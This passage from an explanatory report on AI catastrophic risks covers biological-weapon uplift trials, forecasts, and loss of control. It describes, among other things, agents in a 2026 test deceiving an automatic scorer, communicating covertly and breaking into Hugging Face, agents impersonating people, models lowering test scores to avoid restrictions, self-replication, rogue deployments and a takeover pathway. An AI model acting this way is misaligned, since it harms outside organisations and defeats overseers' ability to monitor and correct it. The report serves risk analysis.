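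AI seemed most useful for growing cells, a task that 68.8% of the AI group completed, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models often gave wrong technical details, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

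The trial was small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The results make it unlikely that AI gave novices a very large benefit in mid-2025, but they do not rule out a modest one.

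These results do not cover 2026 models or what trained biologists could do with AI. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection was still at an early stage of its own laboratory trials, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Written tests and developers' decisions

AI looks much more capable on written tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes another study, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

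Written tests don't measure all the skills that laboratory work requires. A test question is clear and includes the relevant facts, whereas a novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. AISI found that models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on biology questions, but it considers knowledge alone "far from sufficient" for matching an expert's help in the laboratory.

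Manual skill may become less of an obstacle. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks that also require programming, found that leading models match or exceed human experts. It also reports that one model wrote and ran instructions for a robot that assembled DNA in a real laboratory. This was a single step, far short of making a weapon, but it shows that AI can affect laboratory work through robots as well as through people like the trial's novices.

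Developers have had to make decisions before better laboratory evidence exists. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgements can be correct, because a model could help a skilled group use existing methods without enabling it to create a new weapon. They are also consistent with a trial that found little benefit for novices.

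Reflection reached the more reassuring conclusion that neither its Beam model nor a rival, Kimi K3, offers novices material help. In its trial, novices used one of the two models to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. The conclusion is too strong, because a trial with a small sample and a large outlier could easily miss a real effect.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

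In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimates below are the experts' medians for 2028, from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
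| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row would stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions and legally require companies that make DNA to check customers and orders. On these estimates, they would remove almost 90% of the risk AI adds. If each rate stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline rate, 14% at the 1.5% annual rate and 4% with safeguards.

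Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 already did so in April 2025. A later survey suggests that forecasters did not conclude from this that the annual risk had risen to 1.5%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the laboratory trial. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although o3 had already matched the virologists on the test. The median fell to 0.2% among participants who answered again after learning the trial's results. The later survey involved different people and also counted outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars in damage, so the two baselines are not exactly comparable. Still, some experts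 in the first survey may have treated success on the test as a sign of practical abilities that o3 lacked.

The trial surprised most forecasters. They had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. They predicted that 7% would finish in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. If a repeat instead found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, their median outbreak forecast would rise to 0.7%.

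The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In the first round, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The figures also include accidental releases from laboratories, so even the 0.2% is not an estimate of how likely AI is to cause an epidemic. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the risk from lone attackers separately and estimates that the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% under assumed gains in AI help.

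### How the two routes compare

| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 80 nationally significant attacks in one year in the UK alone | Very rare, with a median forecast of 0.2% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents |
| Worst case | Essential services fail for weeks in several countries | A pandemic kills many millions of people |
| Evidence on AI's abilities | Repeated tests of whole attacks, but on simulated networks | Many written tests, but only one large laboratory trial, with 2025 models |
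| Room for defence | Quick repairs, monitoring, backups and AI tools for defenders | Checks on DNA orders and customers, early detection and vaccines |

The evidence about AI capabilities is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons because researchers can safely let an AI system attempt a whole cyberattack, then reset the network and repeat the test. They cannot let anyone attempt a biological attack, so they study harmless parts of the process. Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, by which time companies had released newer models.

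Rare, extreme events account for more of the expected harm from biological weapons than from cyberattacks. A contagious pathogen spreads without further effort from the attacker, and the 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 50 million people. Malware can also spread by itself, but engineers can disconnect computers and rebuild them.

Under the 0.2% annual forecast, if nine in ten such outbreaks killed 200,000 people each and the tenth killed 50 million, the smaller outbreaks would contribute 360 expected deaths a year and the largest 10,000. The total depends far more on the invented 50 million than on the forecast for a typical outbreak, yet no trial of laboratory skills can show how likely such a pandemic is.

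Defence could reduce both risks, but at different points. Cyber defenders have to protect millions of systems, and the NCSC wants organisations to fix dangerous flaws within hours, which is impossible for some old industrial equipment. A biological attacker may need to buy DNA from one of far fewer suppliers. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends screening all but the shortest orders and verifying customers. Defence becomes harder once an outbreak begins because vaccines take time.

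If pathways are weighted by the chance of serious disruption, cyberattacks should therefore rank well ahead of biological weapons. Weighting by expected deaths would probably reverse that order, although this depends on a few very uncertain estimates of the largest pandemics.

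## How plausible is it that AI systems escape human control?

People could lose control of AI actively or passively. In the active version, a misaligned system gains access or computing power, or copies itself, against its operators' wishes, and they cannot stop it. In the passive version, people hand over more and more decisions to AI because it makes them cheaply or well, until they can no longer take those decisions back.

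Definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how severe the outcome must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, counts only cases where AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency planning on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction. The European code of practice sets a lower threshold. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), it covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By that definition, OpenAI arguably lost control of some of its agents for several days in July 2026, although the result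 was not catastrophic.

### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

The main argument for expecting the active version goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. An AI system that has to cut a hospital's energy bill and one that has to prove theorems have unrelated goals, but both would do better with more computing power and wider access, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Resources and continued operation are useful for so many goals that a capable planner might pursue them whatever its developers had asked for. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. A system has a "goal" in this sense if its behaviour keeps pushing towards some outcome even when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings or desires.

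A simplified example shows why resistance to shutdown could be common. A system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which keeps nine others within reach. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten outcomes, there is a 90% chance that it favours staying on. With 99 other outcomes, the chance rises to 99%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

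But developers don't choose goals at random. They can train a system to finish its task and to stop when someone tells it to. Training may produce such a goal even if it is rare among all possible goals. Many useful tasks are also small. A system that has to summarise a contract by noon gains nothing from a second data centre, and trying to get one could make it miss the deadline.

Defenders of the argument reply that training rewards behaviour, and that different goals can produce the same behaviour until conditions change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that answers were correct, but no better at finding correct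 answers. Companies also train agents on long, difficult tasks that reward getting round obstacles, which can include missing permissions.

This is a good reason to doubt that training will reliably produce obedient systems. But it doesn't justify the figure of nine in ten, because nobody knows which goals training tends to produce or how far into the future those goals reach.

### Ability, tendency and opportunity

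Like Shevlane and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates ability from tendency, and it adds opportunity as a third condition. All three must hold before a system can escape. Joe Carlsmith used a longer chain of conditions to estimate the risk numerically.

To escape human control, an AI system would need abilities such as hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to regain control. It might use these abilities because it is misaligned, but a person could also instruct it to undermine control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. A system's opportunities to escape depend on what it is connected to and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot has few chances to copy itself, whereas an agent that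 manages cloud computing has many.

These conditions are linked. The most capable systems are also the most useful, so companies have an incentive to give them the widest access. Competition can strengthen this incentive, because restricting an agent's permissions takes time and makes the agent less productive.

Tendency is the hardest of the three to measure, because leading models can often recognise that they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In 2026, researchers gained a different kind of evidence when agents in tests and training began to affect real computer systems.

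### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week.

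An estimated 30 to 40% of the problems were impossible to solve in the required way, and agents given those problems looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had found those answers, so they set out to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

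The investigators used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The AI tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as more broadly interested in shared infrastructure or login details. Those 66 fit the argument about instrumental goals, since extra access was useful even for a goal as narrow as passing a test. None of the listed reasons was a lasting bid for power.

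The agents' behaviour fits less well with the idea that every system will protect itself. Some ran experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results would help other agents. Others agreed to do so only under pressure. This is not especially reassuring, because a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared project could be harder to stop.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their instructions, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it did.

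OpenAI had an earlier warning. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, and they were also leaving messages for each other there. OpenAI investigated after an outage in early July, paused some tests, erased the messages and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents were communicating again.

The attack did not last long. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The agents had coordinated on a large scale without permission, but they had no reliable way to keep the attack going after an interruption.

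That conclusion covers only part of the incident. The compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, and the investigation did not examine it. The investigators also did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although about 5% of the agents ran on that model. They caught several of its mistakes and expected there were others.

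### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). The earliest break-in happened in April, and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. These break-ins show that a mistake in setting up a test can be enough to harm outsiders. They are weaker evidence of how models tend to behave than the Hugging Face attack, because a model told to attack a practice target may have attacked the wrong one.

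*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, *Scientific American*, August) describes a safety test by the UK's AISI in which agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), some created fake human identities to deceive people. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to share messages about their tasks, and impersonated one of its administrators for unknown reasons. Because deception and unauthorised coordination occurred in several settings, it is harder to blame the July attack on one unusual test.

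Moody considers "rogue" an unhelpful word because it makes software sound human and obscures other issues. A reader of an online essay about the July attack suggested a simpler explanation: the system tries very hard to complete its task, and communicating or hiding information helps it do so. This may well be correct, and the argument about instrumental goals requires nothing more. A system that takes over computers because they help with a task can do as much damage as one with a deeper goal.

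### Copying themselves and staying in operation

A system that could copy itself to computers elsewhere would be harder to shut down. AISI tests for this ability by dividing self-replication into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model onto it. It found that success rates on these tasks in simplified settings rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

The change matters most if a system has to complete several tasks in a row. With five independent steps and a 5% chance of success at each, a system would complete the sequence about once in three million attempts. At 60% per step, it would succeed about once in 13. But a system could also average 60% by succeeding 75% of the time at four steps and always failing the fifth, in which case it would never copy itself.

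There was some evidence of AI self-replication when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, though models could not, for example, reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied files to new servers when it had the chance, after researchers had presented the files as the model's own code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The tests support the view that the ability to self-replicate is growing quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would try it without instructions or how long a copy would survive once people were looking for it.

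An AI system might escape human control without leaving the company that runs it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running inside a company without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored these models. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

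The companies could redact information or withdraw without public notice, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Still, few outsiders have had such close access. The July attack was also consistent with METR's conclusion, since agents started something large without permission but could not sustain it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, is more worried. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that frontier agents would probably be able to establish a covert rogue deployment within six months. She describes how this could lead to a takeover. The agents would weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would come to control its AI development. By then, governments and armies might depend on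 those systems.

Compared with the cheating researchers had seen half a year earlier, Cotra felt that the July attack was "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She was judging how serious the behaviour was, not giving a probability. Her first step has the most support. The later ones require the agents to stay hidden for a long time and keep pursuing the same goal as new models replace old ones, but she wrote that the July agents were not trying very hard to be secretive. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and she thinks they could easily have concealed more if they had been trying to fool people.

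### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose control passively, without AI systems deceiving anyone or escaping. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not work without people. If AI replaces human work and judgement, these institutions have less reason to serve people, and each can make the others less responsive to people too.

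| | Why it has needed people | What AI could change | Effect on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers and customers | More income goes to the owners of AI and less to workers | AI businesses have more money to spend on lobbying and media |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Tax comes mainly from AI businesses, and AI does official work | Governments protect those businesses and have less reason to listen to citizens |
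| Culture | People create ideas and pass them on | AI writes, recommends and keeps people company | People accept a larger role for AI at work and in government |

Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. Some political scientists argue that governments living off oil revenue are less likely to be democratic because they have less need to bargain with taxpayers, although others dispute this. AI could make governments even less dependent on their citizens than oil does, because it could also replace officials and soldiers.

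People would still vote, own companies and make laws, so they could in principle stop the process at any time. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make this difficult. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose customers to a cheaper rival, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its neighbours. Each decision to automate can be sensible for whoever makes it, even if nobody wants the combined result.

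The strength of this pressure is uncertain. Societies sometimes pay to keep people involved. For example, airliners still carry two pilots, although the autopilot does most of the flying. Citizens could also use AI to follow what their governments do, which might make those governments more responsive.

Current evidence concerns individuals and small decisions. In a study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, after several months of using AI, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both results are consistent with people slowly losing the skill and habit of checking AI's work, but neither comes close to showing that a society could lose the ability to govern itself.

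It would also be hard to know when humans had lost control. Suppose an electricity company has 200 engineers who can run the grid by hand. It introduces an AI system that does the job better, and at first the engineers approve every decision. After three years they approve only unusual ones. After ten years 15 engineers remain, and none has ever managed the grid through a storm. The company can still switch the system off, but doing so might cause blackouts across the country. No manager chose to give up control, and it isn't obvious in which year the company lost it.

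Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whether humans have lost control depends on whether regaining it would be "extremely costly", and people will disagree about what cost is acceptable. The grid company might need two years to rehire and retrain engineers. A country that had automated its factories, tax offices and army in the same way could need decades, and its rivals might act before it finished.

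*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that much of the literature never defines what it means to be in control, and that people can lose control without AI gaining it. If automated systems disrupted an economy so badly that no government could manage it, for example, neither people nor AI would control it.

Passive loss of control could also make active loss of control easier. A company that no longer understands its own systems is less likely to notice a misaligned one, and a society that depends on AI will hesitate to switch it off.

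### How experts disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". It mostly discusses active loss of control. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will identify dangerous behaviour and prevent it. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. It endorses neither view and gives no probability, describing loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity.

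In February, the report judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. It also said they could not operate autonomously for long enough for that to happen. That second judgement already looks dated, since some of the agents in the July tests ran for several days. The July attack also weakens the argument that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, because OpenAI had investigated its agents only days earlier and still failed to prevent the attack. But some experts doubt that AI could ever hold on to power against determined opposition, and no system has yet done so.

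## What weights have experts and forecasters given the pathways?

Several groups have tried to weight AI risks by surveying people who study AI or have a record of good forecasts. In a 2020 survey, respondents assumed a catastrophe and estimated each risk's share of it, while respondents in the MIT Delphi study and the LEAP forecasting panel estimated probabilities. Other surveys recorded how concerned people were, or where they wanted money and effort to go. None of these surveys uses the five pathways as its categories, so their results have to be matched to the pathways.

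### Shares of an assumed catastrophe

In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance answered an online survey sent to 135 people. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. They then divided 100% among five explanations and "other scenarios".

Three of the explanations involved misaligned AI. In the first, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In the second, many systems accidentally learn during training to seek influence, and turn against people once they are powerful enough. In the third, which is slower and resembles passive loss of control, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over its future. The other two explanations were a war between humans that AI helped cause or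 worsen, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. These figures total less than 100% because medians, unlike averages, don't have to add up to 100%. The averages were 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other".

Individual researchers had much stronger opinions than these similar medians suggest. Every scenario was given 70% or more by at least one researcher, and 89% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. But they were unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

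The results also depend on how the survey divided the possibilities. The median researcher gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total, though none of them stands out by itself. A single "misaligned AI" option would probably have come first by a wide margin.

These figures are shares of the total risk, so they don't measure how large it is. The survey also took place two years before ChatGPT was released. By then, 69% of the researchers had already become less worried about the single hostile system since entering the field.

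### How the MIT Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues compared many more risks and asked for probabilities. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions to the subject. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the group differed for each risk. For example, 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics, the pressure to release unsafe systems to win a race.

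A Delphi study collects judgments anonymously over several rounds. In September 2025, the experts rated each risk and could explain their ratings. In October, they saw how everyone else had answered, read the anonymous explanations and could change their own answers. They repeated this in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

Anonymity makes participants less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements that come only from misunderstanding a definition. But substantive disagreements can remain. On misalignment, some experts still considered the risk implausible with current kinds of AI, while others thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic".

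For each risk, the experts distributed 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. In a made-up example, an expert rating the risk from cyberattacks and weapons gives these levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points, in that order. This means a 20% chance of catastrophic harm and an average severity of 3.45 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

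Average severity and the chance of catastrophe can rank risks differently. False information had an average severity of 3.44, close to the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe was much lower. The chance of catastrophe is the better guide to mass harm because each level on the severity scale represents roughly a hundred times as much harm as the one below it. Moving from severe to catastrophic therefore adds far more harm than moving from negligible to minor, although both add one point to the score.

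The scale covers ten types of harm, including deaths, financial losses, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. Experts had to rate each risk by its worst type of harm, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $150 billion would therefore count as a catastrophe.

Political harm is harder to rate by severity. On the democracy scale, an authoritarian takeover is "severe", and only a global collapse of democracy or permanent authoritarian rule is "catastrophic", but on the privacy scale a total surveillance state is catastrophic. Two experts who gave the same probability could therefore have imagined very different futures. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths placed at the same level of the scale.

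### What the Delphi experts concluded

The experts rated each risk under two assumptions. "Business as usual" means governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" means they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
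|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues ranked risks by average severity, so misalignment is not among their five most severe. They report that mitigations cut its chance of catastrophe by eight percentage points to 9%, which implies a 17% chance without them. Ranked by that chance, misalignment would be near competitive dynamics and above false information.

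The intervals overlap too much to establish an order among the top risks. They also measure only how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. If experts in general are too worried about AI, all the figures could be too high.

Dangerous capabilities came first partly because the category is so broad that it overlaps with all five pathways. Its 21.5% is therefore not the weight of any one pathway. The category also overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks, so adding the 21.5% to the 21.0% would count some disasters twice.

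These figures also don't show how likely at least one catastrophe is. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. If the same few disasters accounted for most of the estimates, it could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

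Mitigations reduced the estimates for every risk, but by different proportions. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while the chance from power centralization fell by only about two-fifths, even though it started higher and had further to fall. The experts may have thought it easier to restrain a race than to break up power once a few companies or governments hold it. One of them called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk".

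This comparison is still rough, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly. One expert may have imagined better testing by AI companies, and another may have imagined a treaty between governments.

With mitigations, environmental harm was also at 12%, and inequality and unemployment were at 11%. Both risks ranked above misalignment, although neither is usually considered a route to dangerous capabilities. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, fewer than for any other risk, so its ranking is especially uncertain.

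In a separate question, all 272 experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most, which avoids the problem of different experts rating different risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. These results support the high ranking of weapons, cyberattacks and concentrated power, but only about a quarter of the experts chose even the most common risk.

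Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. If the estimates are roughly right, that is a strong reason to act. But the experts are specialists in AI risk without a proven forecasting record, and some nominated themselves for the study, so the group may be more worried than other people who know the field.

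### What difference rapid progress makes

LEAP used a much higher threshold. In the same survey wave as its forecasts about authoritarian governments, the panel forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people at today's population.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

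In the panel's forecasts, rapid progress makes a catastrophe about twelve times as likely by 2030 and five times as likely by 2050 or 2100. Optimists and pessimists both argued that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a larger one killed 10% of humanity.

This comparison is the closest any of the surveys comes to weighting self-improvement, which could increase risk by speeding up progress. It is an indirect measure because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030, and AI could reach that level through larger investments and human research as well as through self-improvement.

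LEAP also asked about catastrophes of this size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for catastrophes due to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Respondents who gave AI a high share thought it would play some part in almost every possible catastrophe, while others considered the main non-AI causes large risks in their own right.

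These forecasts cover all AI pathways together. LEAP came closer to comparing pathways when it asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. For the experts, this implies roughly a 31% chance by that date.

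The causes panel members mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

An infrastructure error can happen without an attacker or a misaligned system. For example, a faulty program that shuts down the ventilation in several hospitals could kill 50 people. Accidents like this fall largely outside the five pathways. They are also much less likely to kill 800 million people, so LEAP's list of causes is a poor guide to how its members would weight the causes of the larger catastrophe.

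### Concern and priorities

Other surveys are broader but less precise about individual risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. More than half thought that six of the 11 scenarios listed, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. At least a third said the same about each of the 11, according to AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey.

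The answers show that AI researchers worry about many different risks, but not how likely they think each one is, because concern can reflect severity as well as likelihood. Someone might be very concerned about misinformation because they expect a lot of it, and equally concerned about an engineered virus that they consider unlikely but that could kill millions.

AI Impacts published the next edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%.

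The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion changed less than that suggests. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between a third and a half of the participants had already answered 10% or more, depending on the wording. In the new edition, 51% did so across three versions of the question. One of the four versions used in 2023 had already produced a median of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

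The extinction question doesn't separate the pathways. A bioweapon that killed everyone would count, and so would a misaligned system that took permanent control. Only about 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

In a February 2026 survey, 59 participants in a summit on existential risk rated whether people working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The respondents were mostly leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

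The second score is close to zero, the same as if eight of the 59 had chosen "less" and everyone else had wanted no change. The score doesn't show that participants who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned takeover, while those who expected this later leaned towards spending less.

The question was about changes to existing efforts, and misaligned AI already receives much of the attention in this field, so neither score shows which takeover the participants considered more likely. One participant said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Another wanted less work on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it anyway.

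The choice of participants may also have affected the result. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and had recommended essays calling for more attention to human takeover. An organiser replied that participants' votes soon determined which ones were most prominent, and that many had probably answered before reading the essays. The survey is good evidence that this group wanted to change its priorities, but weak evidence about AI safety researchers in general.

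Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on one of the few polls with a direct question about self-improvement, a small online poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its wider effects on society. But "plausible" can mean a 5% chance to one person and a 50% chance to another, so the poll gives only a rough idea of the weight these researchers would put on self-improvement.

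### Which rankings recur

Cyberattacks rank high in both the Delphi study and LEAP, but weapons rank less consistently. The Delphi study puts weapons and cyberattacks in one category, so its 21.0% can't be divided between them. LEAP's members mentioned deliberate weaponization less often than cyberattacks, but they were considering an event that might kill as few as 50 people. Neither result shows whether biological weapons or cyberattacks carry more risk of a very large catastrophe.

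Concentrated power also comes up repeatedly. It ranked third by chance of catastrophe in the Delphi study and second among the experts' top concerns. The summit participants wanted more work on human takeover, and more than half of AI Impacts' respondents worried about authoritarian control. These surveys don't all measure the same danger, though. The Delphi category includes companies and individuals who keep most of AI's benefits for themselves, which can happen without a coup or a dictatorship.

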